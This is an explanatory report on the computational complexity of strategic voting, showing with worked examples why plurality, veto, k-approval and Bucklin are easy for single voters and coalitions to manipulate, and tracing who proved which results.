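# Why plurality, veto, k-approval and Bucklin are easy to manipulate, and what that means for computational barriers to manipulation

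## Voting rules, manipulation and the idea of protection by computation

A voting rule is a procedure for choosing a winner from a set of ballots, each of which usually ranks all the candidates from best to worst. A voter *manipulates* the election if she casts a ballot that differs from her true preferences to get a better result. This is also called tactical or strategic voting, and the term "manipulation" is neutral. Since the late 1980s, researchers in computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science, have studied how much computation a manipulator needs to work out which ballot to cast. Some rules seem to require a great deal, but plurality, veto, k-approval and Bucklin require very little, even when many voters with votes of equal weight act together.

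*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a survey chapter by Conitzer and Walsh, gives a small example. Three voters choose among a, b and c under plurality, where each voter gives one point to the candidate she ranks first and the candidate with the most points wins. Ties are broken alphabetically. The first voter ranks a first, the second ranks b first, and the third prefers c to b and b to a. If the third voter votes honestly, each candidate gets one point and a, her least favourite, wins the tie. If she ranks b first instead, b wins by two points to one.

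When many voters vote strategically at once, the result can be one that almost nobody wanted. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) gives an invented example with 209 voters and three options, B, L and U, where a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. On honest ballots B beats L by 307 points to 306, and U, the last choice of 202 voters, has 14. If every supporter of B and of L moves the main rival down to last place, U wins with 216 points. Conitzer and Walsh add that a well-liked candidate can lose merely because everyone expects them to lose, and that voters who know less about the race cast less effective votes.

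### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Could a better rule remove the temptation? Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that none can, under fairly mild conditions. Take a rule that always names exactly one winner, leaves nothing to chance, chooses among three or more candidates and accepts every possible ranking as a ballot. Then at least one of the following holds:

1. One fixed voter is a dictator, whose first choice wins whatever the others do.
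2. Some candidate can never win, whatever the ballots.
3. In some election, some voter gains by manipulating.

Hardly anyone would accept a rule of the first or second kind, so manipulation remains.

The theorem depends on each of its conditions. With two candidates, no voter can gain by lying under majority voting. If the candidates stand on a line from left to right and every voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite, electing the median voter's favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie, but real preferences need not fit such a line. Choosing the winner partly by chance can remove the incentive too, but Gibbard showed in 1977 that every lottery that does so is a mixture of rules in which a single voter decides and rules in which only two candidates can win. The theorem guarantees that a manipulable election exists, but not that such elections are common.

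### The rules

Four of the rules used here are *positional scoring rules*. Such a rule gives points by position on each ballot and elects the candidate with most points, so a list of numbers, one for each position, describes it completely. With m candidates:

- **Plurality** is (1, 0, …, 0).
- **Veto** is (1, …, 1, 0). Each voter in effect strikes out one candidate.
- **k-approval** gives one point to each of the first k candidates, so plurality is 1-approval and veto is (m − 1)-approval.
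- **Borda** is (m − 1, m − 2, …, 0).

Bucklin chooses winners by majority instead of by total. It first counts how many ballots rank each candidate first. If no candidate is first on more than half of the ballots, it counts first and second places together, then the top three, and so on, stopping as soon as someone passes half. *Simplified Bucklin* elects every candidate who has passed half at that depth, while *full Bucklin* elects whichever of them has the highest count there. Papers use these names inconsistently. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) uses plain "Bucklin" for the simplified rule, *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) uses it for the full one, and *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) treats the two as separate rules.

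Maximin, Copeland and ranked pairs use head-to-head contests, in which a beats b if more voters rank a above b than b above a. **Copeland** gives a candidate one point for each contest won and, in the usual version, half a point for each tie. **Maximin** scores each candidate by their worst contest, which is the smallest number of voters who rank that candidate above any one rival, and elects the candidate with the highest score. **Ranked pairs** fixes the results of the contests one at a time, from the largest victory to the smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already fixed. The candidate at the top of the resulting ranking wins.

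The **single transferable vote (STV)** is called instant-runoff voting when there is one seat to fill. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate it ranks, and repeats until only one candidate is left.

Nine voters and four candidates are enough to set several of these rules against each other:

- 4 voters: a > b > c > d
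- 3 voters: b > c > d > a
- 2 voters: c > d > a > b

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | a |
| 2-approval (top two places) | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 | b |
| Veto (every place but the last) | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | c |

For Bucklin a majority is five ballots. Nobody has five first places. Within the top two places b has seven ballots and c has five, so both pass half at the same depth. Simplified Bucklin leaves b and c tied, and full Bucklin elects b. (Borda also elects b on these ballots, while maximin, ranked pairs and STV elect a.)

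### Easy and hard problems

Suppose a manipulator knows everyone else's ballot. She could try every ranking she might submit and see who wins each time. With five candidates there are 120 rankings, but with twenty there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take 77 years to test at a billion per second. How hard manipulation is to compute therefore depends on whether there is a faster method.

Computer scientists call a problem easy if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, here the number of candidates and ballots. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense, which is how this report uses the word. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. Manipulation is normally in NP because a winning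 ballot serves as the proof, and a computer can check it by counting the votes.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also lies in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a known NP-hard problem into it. Researchers have identified tens of thousands of NP-complete problems this way, and as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), either all of them have a fast solution or none does. Nobody has proved which. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026), and every claim that a voting rule is hard to manipulate depends on that belief.

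In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem in logic. Older papers often say that NP-complete problems take exponential time, which now needs qualifying. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but it is still far from polynomial. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it does not carry over to NP problems in general and gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example. In what follows, "hard" therefore means only NP-hard.

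NP-hardness also describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow or wrong on some inputs, but many other inputs may be trivial. With three candidates, a single manipulator has only six rankings to try, whatever the rule, so manipulation by one voter can become hard only as the number of candidates grows.

### The proposal of 1989

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns whether a profitable false ballot exists, but a voter must also find it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that a rule manipulable in principle might be safe in practice, "even assuming free and perfect information", because working out the right ballot takes too long. They wanted rules that are easy to use but hard to abuse, and compared them to ciphers, where the intended reader can decode a message quickly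 but an eavesdropper can't.

Hannu Nurmi had earlier suggested comparing rules by how much a manipulator needs to know. Bartholdi and colleagues instead assumed that she has full information, although real voters have polls at best, and measured the time it takes to process it. They argued that someone who designs a protection should assume the worst. Faliszewski and Procaccia likewise argue that if the task is hard for manipulators with every advantage, it must be hard for those with fewer. But a problem that is easy under full information may get harder when some of the ballots are unknown.

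Their first result was discouraging. A simple greedy procedure, which fills in the ballot from the top down, finds a winning ballot for a single voter in polynomial time under plurality, Borda, maximin, Copeland and many other rules. To find a rule that resists this procedure, they borrowed a tie-break from chess. Copeland scores often tie, and chess federations break ties in round-robin tournaments by looking at the strength of the opponents each player has beaten. Similarly, *second-order Copeland* elects, among the candidates tied on Copeland score, the one whose defeated rivals have the largest sum of Copeland scores. In the nine-ballot election, b and c tie with two head-to-head wins each. The candidates that b defeated, c and d, have 2 + 1 = 3 points between them, while those that c defeated, d and a, have 1 + 1 = 2, so b wins.

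Under this rule, a manipulator can't evaluate each position on her ballot separately, because the order in which she ranks two minor candidates changes their scores and, through them, the scores of everyone who beat them. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a winning ballot exists is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as an election. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not-z", and asks for a way to make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true item. Each clause becomes a candidate, and so do x and not-x for every variable. The other voters' ballots leave x exactly tied with not-x and decide all the remaining contests by two votes, a margin one voter can't overturn. The manipulator can therefore only break the ties, and with n variables there are 2ⁿ ways to do so.

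Let p be the candidate she wants to elect. Every clause candidate ties with p on ordinary Copeland score and trails p by three points on the tie-break. Only the three items in the clause can supply those points, one each, by winning their tied contests. If all three win, the clause candidate ties with p on the tie-break too. If we count an item as true when it loses its contest, p wins alone exactly when every clause contains a true item. A fast method for finding the manipulator's ballot would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

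Two years later Bartholdi and Orlin proved that a single manipulator also faces an NP-complete problem under STV, which real electorates use. This hardness does not depend on a contrived tie-break, since Conitzer and Walsh note that it survives in elections where no tie ever occurs. By 2010 Faliszewski and Procaccia could name only one more natural rule, ranked pairs, that was known to be this hard for a single voter to manipulate. Bartholdi and colleagues had conceded that a worst-case theorem does not rule out shortcuts that work in most real elections.

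### Variants of the problem

In its general form the question reads as follows.

*Given:* the candidates, the ballots of the nonmanipulators, the number of manipulators, and a preferred candidate p.

*Question:* can the manipulators fill in their ballots so that p wins?

The 1989 version of the problem has one manipulator. The version with several is called *coalitional manipulation*, and researchers assume that the coalition's members coordinate perfectly. The name is slightly imprecise, because a coalition may succeed with honest ballots, but it is still used.

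The nine-ballot election shows why the number of manipulators matters. Under plurality a wins with four points, and three voters rank a last. If these three are the manipulators and they prefer c, the result depends on how many of them move c to the top. If one does so while the other two stay with b, c has three points and still loses. If two do, c has four points and ties with a. If all three do, c wins with five. Whether two are enough depends on the standard of success. Under the *co-winner* standard the preferred candidate p only has to tie for first place or better, and under the *unique-winner* standard p must be first alone. For some rules the manipulation problem is easy under one standard and hard under the other, so a theorem proved under one may fail under the other.

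Votes may also carry *weights*. A shareholder's vote counts once for every share, and the US electoral college gives states different numbers of votes. A voter of weight 3 counts as three identical ballots, whereas three separate voters can cast different ones. In the *unweighted* problem, all votes count equally.

All of this is *constructive* manipulation, which aims to make a given candidate win. *Destructive* manipulation aims to stop a given candidate from winning. If the rule always names a single winner, the destructive problem can't be much harder than the constructive one, because the manipulators can check, for each of the other candidates, whether they can make that candidate win.

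One objection to this set-up is that a real voter doesn't start with a fixed p, but wants the best result she can get by her own ranking. Conitzer and Walsh observe that she can find it with the same trick, by asking the yes-or-no question for each candidate in turn, from her favourite down, and stopping at the first "yes". With m candidates this takes at most m questions, so if each is easy, the whole search is easy. The three voters above, who share the ranking b > c > d > a, would ask about b first. Even with all three votes, b has only three points against four for a, so the answer is no. The answer for c is yes, so c is the best they can do. A voter can't avoid the question either, because she can't know her best achievable result without knowing whether her favourite can win.

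## How a single voter finds a winning ballot

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick called their procedure Greedy-Manipulation. The voter who uses it knows every other ballot and wants to elect p. She fills in her own ballot from the top down:

1. Put p in first place.
2. For the next free place, look for a candidate not yet on the ballot who could stand there without overtaking p. If several could, take any of them.
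3. If nobody could, stop and conclude that no ballot elects p. Otherwise go back to step 2 until the ballot is full.

She never has to undo an earlier choice.

### An example under Borda

Three voters have cast the ballots a > p > b > c, p > a > b > c and c > a > b > p. Under Borda, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last, a has 7 points, p has 5, and b and c have 3 each. The fourth voter's true ranking is p > a > b > c. If she votes honestly, a beats p by 9 points to 8.

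The voter ranks p first, which gives p 8 points. Second place is worth 2 points and would bring a to 9, so she puts b there instead, which gives b only 5. Third place is worth 1 point and would bring a level with p at 8. The co-winner standard allows this tie, so she can cast p > b > a > c. Under the unique-winner standard she has to rank a last, so she casts p > b > c > a, and p wins alone with 8 points to a's 7.

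She could not have elected c instead. If she ranks c first, c has 6 points. She can put b second (5 points) and p third (6 points, a tie), but a has 7 points even in last place. No candidate can therefore fill the last place, and the procedure correctly ends in failure.

Real elections usually need a single winner, so a rule often comes with a fixed order for breaking ties. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon observe in *Ties Matter* that the procedure needs only a small change to handle such an order. A rival who would win a tie against p must score strictly less than p, while one who would lose the tie may score the same. If ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet, a must again go last.

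### Why the procedure is correct

Keep the other ballots fixed and write s(x, B) for the score of candidate x when the manipulator casts ballot B. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the procedure never misses a winning ballot if the rule has scores with two properties:

- Responsiveness: a candidate with the highest score wins.
- Monotonicity: if every candidate below x on ballot B is also below x on ballot B′, then s(x, B) ≤ s(x, B′). In other words, x can't lose points when more candidates stand below x.

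Monotonicity implies that a candidate's score depends on which candidates the voter ranks below them, but not on the order of those candidates. If two ballots have exactly the same candidates below x, the condition applies in both directions, so x has the same score on both. Conitzer and Walsh point out that this makes step 2 possible. When the voter considers x for the next free place, she knows that every other candidate not yet on the ballot would be below x, so she can work out x's final score before deciding the rest of the ballot.

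If she fills the ballot, p wins, because no candidate overtook p when she placed them and no score changed afterward. It is harder to show that no winning ballot exists when she gets stuck.

Suppose she is stuck, but some ballot W would have elected p. Let U be the set of candidates she has not yet placed, and let u be the member of U who stands highest on W. Now take her unfinished ballot, put u in the next free place and add the rest of U below in any order. Call the result B. Then:

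- s(u, B) ≤ s(u, W), because only the rest of U is below u on B, and all of them are below u on W too.
- s(u, W) ≤ s(p, W), because p wins when she casts W.
- s(p, W) ≤ s(p, B), because p is first on B, with everyone else below.

Together these give s(u, B) ≤ s(p, B), so u could have taken the next place without overtaking p. This contradicts the assumption that the voter was stuck, so W can't exist. *Strategic Manipulation in Elections* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) gives the version for a unique winner, where the middle inequality becomes strict and the rest stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on how she filled the earlier places, so she can choose any candidate who fits.

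With m candidates, the procedure takes at most m² score computations, because it fills at most m places and computes at most m scores for each. For twenty candidates, it takes at most 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 score computations, whereas trying every ranking would mean checking about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ballots. To find the best result she can get, the voter runs the procedure at most 19 times, once for each candidate other than the one who wins if she votes honestly, which takes at most 3,610 score computations in total.

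### Which rules it covers

The 1989 paper names only the first four rules in the table, but veto, k-approval and Bucklin satisfy the same conditions.

| Rule | Score of x | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first places from the others, plus 1 if all other candidates are below x | named in 1989 |
| Borda | points from the others, plus the number of candidates below x | named in 1989 |
| Maximin | votes for x in x's worst head-to-head contest | named in 1989 |
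| Copeland | head-to-head wins minus losses | named in 1989 |
| Veto | points from the others, plus 1 if anyone is below x | follows from the theorem |
| k-approval | points from the others, plus 1 if at least m − k candidates are below x | follows from the theorem |
| Simplified Bucklin | the depth at which x passes half, with a minus sign | follows from the theorem |
| Full Bucklin | the same depth, then the number of ballots at that depth | follows from the theorem |

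Elkind and Erdélyi (2012) note in *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty* that the algorithm works for every positional scoring rule, although Bartholdi and colleagues discuss only two. It works because a higher place never earns a candidate fewer points. For these rules, the voter can skip the tests and rank p first, then the others from the fewest points to the most, because if any remaining candidate can take the next place without stopping p from winning, the one with the fewest points can.

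Under k-approval, the manipulator gives one point to p and must also give one point to each of k − 1 rivals. So p can be a co-winner exactly when, on the other ballots, no rival leads p by two or more points and at least k − 1 rivals don't lead p at all. Under plurality, where k = 1, only the first requirement remains. Under veto, where k = m − 1, the second requirement means that at most one rival may be ahead of p, and the manipulator vetoes that rival.

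Bucklin needs slightly more care. In *Complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation under some common voting rules*, Xia, Conitzer and colleagues score each candidate by depth, the smallest k for which more than half of the voters rank the candidate in their top k. A smaller depth is better, so the score has a minus sign in the table. Moving x up on a ballot can lower x's depth but never raise it, so simplified Bucklin is monotone.

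Full Bucklin also compares the size of the majority, which can fall when x moves up. Suppose that five of ten ballots have x in the top two and nine have x in the top three. Then x passes half at depth three, with nine ballots. If one voter moves x from third place to second, x passes half at depth two, with six ballots. The score of x still goes up, because full Bucklin compares depth first and uses the size of the majority only to break ties. If the depth stays the same, the majority at that depth can't shrink. The score is therefore monotone.

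A manipulator can succeed under simplified Bucklin but fail under full Bucklin. Suppose a tenth voter who wants c to win joins the nine from the earlier example (four a > b > c > d, three b > c > d > a, two c > d > a > b). A majority is now six. If she ranks c first, c is in the top two on six ballots, but b is already in the top two on seven of the other nine. Under simplified Bucklin, she can make c a co-winner by voting c > a > d > b. Under full Bucklin, b wins however she votes, because b is in the top two on at least seven ballots and c on at most six.

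The theorem also covers rules that don't give points for places. Singh and de Raaij work through an election under Llull's rule, which gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win. Four voters have cast the ballots a > b > c > d > e, b > a > d > e > c and two copies of e > c > b > a > d. A fifth voter wants a to win. If she puts a first, a wins three contests. b would win four contests in second place, and three in third place behind c or in fourth place behind c and d. Three wins would tie a, so she has to put b last, where b wins only two. Her ballot a > c > d > e > b elects a, even though b still beats a head to head.

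Combining scores in a more complicated formula doesn't make manipulation hard either. Bartholdi and colleagues remark that any increasing function of monotone scores is still monotone, such as a third of the Borda score plus a fifth of the Copeland score plus two sevenths of the maximin score. Elkind and Erdélyi wrote in 2012 that, as far as they knew, the same algorithm finds a winning ballot for every classic rule shown to be easy for a single voter to manipulate.

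### Where it breaks down

Under STV, even the first step, ranking p first, can be a mistake. Suppose six voters rank p first, four vote a > b > p and four vote b > p > a, and that a tie for last place eliminates the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. If a fifteenth voter ranks p first, a and b tie with four votes each and a is eliminated. The four ballots for a pass to b, who beats p by eight to seven. If she ranks a first instead, b is eliminated with four votes, those ballots pass to p, and p beats a by ten to five. Ranking a first helps p by eliminating b, the stronger opponent, so no monotone score can describe STV.

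Second-order Copeland violates monotonicity because the order of two other candidates can change p's score. Suppose p beats y but loses to z, and the other ballots leave y and z exactly tied. The manipulator puts p first either way. If she ranks y above z, y wins their contest, and y's higher Copeland score raises p's tie-break score. If she ranks z above y, z's higher Copeland score doesn't raise p's tie-break score, because p lost to z. The same candidates are below p on both ballots, so monotonicity would require p to have the same score on both.

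### Why a second manipulator changes the problem

The proof assumes that all ballots but one are fixed. When two voters manipulate together, each voter's best ballot depends on the other's, and a ballot that looks sensible by itself can leave the partner with no way to win.

In a Borda election with five candidates, places are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose two nonmanipulators have voted c > a > d > b > p and d > b > c > a > p. Then c and d have 6 points each, a and b have 4 each, and p has none. Two manipulators who both rank p first bring p to 8, so a and b can each take 4 more points without overtaking p, and c and d can each take 2. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's*, call this allowance a candidate's gap. The total points a candidate gets from the two manipulators' ballots must fit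 within its gap.

Suppose the first manipulator ranks the rivals from weakest to strongest, as a single manipulator safely could, and casts p > a > b > c > d. Now a and c have 7 points, and b and d have 6. The second manipulator must give 3 points to one of them, and that rival ends with at least 9, ahead of p's 8. The greedy procedure correctly finds no winning second ballot, because the first ballot has already made one impossible. If the two manipulators instead cast p > a > c > b > d and p > b > d > a > c, all five candidates finish on 8 and p is a co-winner.

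*An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) describes an infinite family of elections in which Reverse, which fills in ballots one at a time, ranking rivals from weakest to strongest, needs three manipulators although two are enough. Finding the right pair of ballots is NP-hard for Borda, but the failure of a greedy method doesn't prove that a problem is hard. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016) considers rules that take points off only for the last two places on a ballot. Under these rules, a coalition can fail if each member ranks the strongest remaining rival last, yet a different algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time.

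## Coalitions under plurality, veto and k-approval

Under k-approval, every approval is worth one point, so a coalition only has to decide how many approvals each candidate should get in total. It can then check by simple arithmetic whether its preferred candidate p can win. Under Borda, the places on a ballot are worth different numbers of points, so even two manipulators may be unable to fill in their ballots in a way that gives each candidate the intended total.

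### The counting test

Suppose there are t manipulators with equal votes, and let s(c) be the number of approvals candidate c gets from the other voters. Every manipulator should approve their preferred candidate p, because one who leaves p out can move an approval from some rival to p (Lin 2010, *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*). This gives p a point, takes one from the rival and leaves all other scores unchanged, so it can't stop p from winning. With every manipulator's approval, p finishes with s(p) + t points.

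Each manipulator has k − 1 approvals left, which she must give to rivals. So the manipulators have to distribute (k − 1)t approvals among the rivals without lifting any of them above p. Under approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like, the coalition would approve only p.

Under the co-winner standard, a rival c may finish with at most s(p) + t points, which leaves c space for s(p) + t − s(c) more. But c can't receive more than t approvals from the coalition either, because nobody can approve the same candidate twice. The smaller of these two numbers is c's *room*:

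room(c) = min(t, s(p) + t − s(c))

The manipulators can make p a co-winner exactly when two conditions hold:

1. No rival has negative room.
2. The rooms of all the rivals add up to at least (k − 1)t.

If either condition fails, p can't win. A rival with negative room finishes ahead of p even if no manipulator approves them. If the rooms add up to less than (k − 1)t, some rival must receive more approvals than they have room for.

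In a 2-approval election with three manipulators, the other voters have given p 4 points, a 6, b 6, c 5 and d 7. If all three manipulators approve p, it finishes on 7. Without overtaking p, a and b can each receive one more approval, c two and d none, for a total of four. The manipulators have only three other approvals to give, so they can make p a joint winner, for example by approving {p, a}, {p, b} and {p, c}. Then p, a, b and d all finish on 7, and c on 6.

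Now suppose that a and b start with 7 points instead of 6. Nobody starts above p's final score of 7, so p would still be a co-winner if the manipulators could approve p alone. But they must also approve somebody else, and only c can gain points without overtaking p. Since c can take only two of the three extra approvals, whoever gets the third finishes with 8 points and the coalition fails.

The limit of t approvals per rival can also decide the result. Under 3-approval, suppose two manipulators face the scores p 5, a 7, b 1, c 7 and d 7. Again p finishes on 7, and b could take six more points without overtaking p. But the two manipulators must give four approvals to p's rivals, and they can approve b only twice. At least two approvals must therefore go to a, c or d, which have no room for any, so p can't win.

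### Dealing out the approvals

To show that the two conditions are enough, we must show that the manipulators can produce any totals satisfying them by casting t valid ballots, each with k different names.

If both conditions hold, the manipulators can choose a number of approvals for each rival, no greater than that rival's room, so that the numbers add up to (k − 1)t. They then list each rival's name that many times, keeping copies of the same name together. They assign the first name to manipulator 1, the second to manipulator 2 and so on, returning to manipulator 1 after every t names.

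Each manipulator receives exactly k − 1 names. These names are all different, because names dealt to the same manipulator are at least t places apart in the list, while a rival's copies fill at most t consecutive places. Each manipulator then adds p to complete a valid ballot. No rival gets more approvals than they have room for, so p is a co-winner.

For example, suppose three manipulators vote under 3-approval and the current scores are p 4, a 5, b 2, c 6 and d 7. All three approve p, who finishes on 7. They can then give 2 approvals to a, 3 to b, 1 to c and none to d without pushing anyone above p. That makes six, exactly the number they must give to candidates other than p. Listing each candidate once per approval gives a, a, b, b, b, c. Manipulator 1 gets the first and fourth entries, a and b. Manipulator 2 gets the second and fifth, also a and b, and manipulator 3 gets the third and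 sixth, b and c. Xia and colleagues assign ballot places in the same way in their algorithm for Bucklin.

Once the other ballots are counted, the test takes one short calculation per rival and one addition, regardless of the coalition's size. When t = 1, it gives the same condition as the greedy procedure for a single voter.

### How large the coalition has to be

The same test also gives the smallest coalition that can succeed. Let lead(c) be the number of points by which c is ahead of p on the other voters' ballots, or zero if c isn't ahead:

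lead(c) = max(0, s(c) − s(p))

A manipulator who approves p but not c reduces this lead by one, and a manipulator who approves both leaves it unchanged. So at least lead(c) manipulators must leave c out. With m candidates, each of them leaves out m − k rivals. In these terms c's room is t − lead(c), and the two conditions say that t must be at least the largest lead and that (m − k)t must be at least the sum of the leads. The smallest coalition therefore has

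max(largest lead, sum of leads ÷ (m − k), rounded up)

members. In the first 2-approval example the leads are 2, 2, 1 and 3. The largest is 3, and their sum, 8, divided by 3 also rounds up to 3, so no coalition smaller than three could have succeeded. When a and b start with 7 points, the leads are 3, 3, 1 and 3. They add up to 10, and the coalition needs a fourth member.

Under **plurality** (k = 1), a manipulator who votes for p gives no rival a point. The sum of the rivals' leads can't exceed m − 1 times the largest lead, so only the largest lead matters. If all t manipulators vote for p, p is a co-winner exactly when no rival is more than t points ahead before the coalition votes. Conitzer and Walsh call the problem for a single voter "computationally trivial", because she only has to check what happens when she ranks her candidate first. The same is true of a coalition whose votes count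 equally.

**Veto** (k = m − 1) is the opposite case, because each manipulator leaves out only one rival, the one she vetoes. Here it is more natural to count vetoes than approvals. Let v(c) be the number of vetoes that the other voters have cast against c. No manipulator vetoes p, so p finishes with v(p), and every rival with fewer vetoes has to be brought up to that number. The coalition can make p a co-winner exactly when

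Σ max(0, v(p) − v(c)) ≤ t,

where the sum runs over all the rivals. Suppose p has 5 vetoes, a has 3, b has 4 and c has 5. Then a needs two more vetoes and b needs one, so three manipulators can produce a four-way tie and two can't. If the coalition has more members than it needs, the others can veto any rival they like.

The next table shows how the required coalition size changes with k. There are five candidates, and the four rivals lead p by 2, 2, 1 and 3 points in every row.

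| Rule | Rivals each manipulator leaves out | Manipulators needed for a tie | Manipulators needed to win alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2-approval | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3-approval | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Veto | 1 | 8 | 12 |

Veto requires far more manipulators than plurality to overcome the same leads, but the number is just as easy to compute. How many manipulators an election takes is a separate question from how computationally hard it is to manipulate.

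The last column uses the unique-winner standard, under which every rival must finish at least one point behind p. This takes one point off the space each rival has:

room(c) = min(t, s(p) + t − s(c) − 1)

The two conditions and the proof stay the same. In the formula for the smallest coalition, each lead becomes max(0, s(c) − s(p) + 1), so a rival who is level with p counts as one point ahead. For veto the test becomes

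Σ max(0, v(p) − v(c) + 1) ≤ t.

When p, a, b and c have 5, 3, 4 and 5 vetoes, electing p outright takes three more vetoes against a, two against b and one against c. The coalition therefore needs six members, twice as many as for a tie. In the first 2-approval example, it needs four members instead of three. They can approve {p, a}, {p, b}, {p, c} and {p, c}, which gives p 8 approvals and each rival 7. If a fixed order breaks ties, the stricter formula applies only to the rivals who would win a tie against p.

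A coalition that only wants to stop some candidate w from winning has an even easier problem. It needs one other candidate to finish ahead of w, so all its members approve that candidate and leave w out. Lin checks whether this works for each candidate other than w, but under k-approval checking the one with the most points is enough. In the first example, d leads with 7 points and a has 6. Two manipulators can stop d by approving a, who then finishes with 8.

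### Filling in one ballot at a time

The counting test computes all the totals before anyone fills in a ballot. Lin's own algorithm is greedy and has the manipulators vote one after another, each approving p and the k − 1 rivals with the fewest points at that moment. In the first example, the first manipulator approves p and c, which brings c level with a and b on 6 points. The next two can then approve p and a, and p and b, so p again finishes in a tie on 7.

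Under Borda, a greedy procedure can leave the last manipulator with no way to win. To rule this out under k-approval, it is enough to prove that if the coalition can elect p, it can do so with the greedy ballot as one of its ballots. The remaining manipulators then face the same problem with one fewer voter, and the argument repeats.

Lin's proof has a small gap because it assumes that the manipulators can always exchange approvals, without changing any candidate's total, until one of them has the greedy ballot. Suppose two manipulators under 3-approval together give two approvals to a rival x and one each to the two weakest rivals, a and b. Both must approve x to keep these totals, so neither can have the greedy ballot {p, a, b}. The theorem is still true, because the coalition can change the totals slightly when an exchange isn't possible.

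To see this, take any set of ballots that elects p and on which every manipulator approves p. If the first manipulator approves a rival x who isn't among the k − 1 weakest, she must have left out some rival y who is. So s(y) ≤ s(x), and there are two cases:

- Another manipulator approves y but not x. The two of them swap x and y, and all the totals stay the same.
- Every other manipulator who approves y also approves x. Since the first manipulator approves x but not y, the coalition gives x at least one more approval than y. She can replace x with y, because y's final score will then be no higher than x's was before, and x was not ahead of p.

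Either way, she has replaced x with one of the weakest rivals and p still wins. After at most k − 1 such steps she has the greedy ballot.

Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia (2010), in *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, solved the problem by translating it into one of scheduling jobs on machines. Each rival is a job, and the rival's lead over p is the amount of work the job requires. Each manipulator's ballot is one unit of time. The m − k places on the ballot that earn no point are the machines, and each machine can do one unit of work on one job in that time. A job can't run on two machines at once, because a rival can't appear twice on a ballot, but it can stop and continue later. The size of the smallest successful coalition is the shortest time in which the machines can finish all the jobs.

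Because all these machines work at the same speed, always working on the jobs with the most left to do gives the best schedule. For the manipulators, this means approving everyone except the m − k rivals who are furthest ahead. Apart from ties, this method produces the same ballots as Lin's approach, which the scheduling paper describes as "completely different".

### Who proved what

The result for plurality goes back to Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, a journal article that combines conference papers from 2002 and 2003. They studied coalitions whose votes may have different weights and determined, for nine rules, how many candidates are needed to make manipulation hard. The number is three, four or seven for some rules, while for others, including plurality, manipulation never becomes hard. The plurality result also covers equal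 votes, the special case in which every weight is 1.

Conitzer and colleagues also noted that if the number of candidates is fixed and all votes have equal weight, the problem is easy under any rule whose winner is quick to compute. Only the number of manipulators who choose each ranking matters. With m candidates there are m! rankings, so t manipulators have at most (t + 1)^(m!) combinations to try, which is polynomial in t when m is fixed. The method is hardly practical, since ten manipulators and five candidates already give about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Still, with equal votes the problem can be hard under such rules only if the number of candidates can grow, and the counting test works for any number of candidates.

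For veto, the credit goes to Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, a shorter version of which appeared at a conference in 2008. In their greedy algorithm for scoring rules, each manipulator in turn ranks p first and the rivals from the lowest current score to the highest. Under veto, she therefore vetoes whichever rival is strongest at that moment. Xia and colleagues cite the easiness of veto with equal votes as a corollary of this work. (Once the votes have different weights, veto becomes hard with only three candidates.)

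Credit for the k-approval result is less clear. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, by Edith Hemaspaandra and Henning Schnoor, attributes it to the 2009 paper by Zuckerman and colleagues. There is a good case for this, because under k-approval their algorithm has each manipulator approve p and the k − 1 weakest rivals, as Lin's does. But Procaccia, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, presented the result as a new corollary in the scheduling paper in June 2010. That paper's introduction names only plurality and veto as examples of scoring rules already known to be easy.

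Lin's paper, in a version dated 27 May 2010, proves the same theorem in a slightly more general form, where the number of approvals may depend on the number of candidates, as when everyone approves half of them. The scheduling paper mentions that Lin had recently made the same observation, and Lin cites a 2009 personal communication from Procaccia. These two 2010 papers therefore appear to contain the earliest explicit statements for every k, although Procaccia knew the result by 2009 and the algorithm itself is older.

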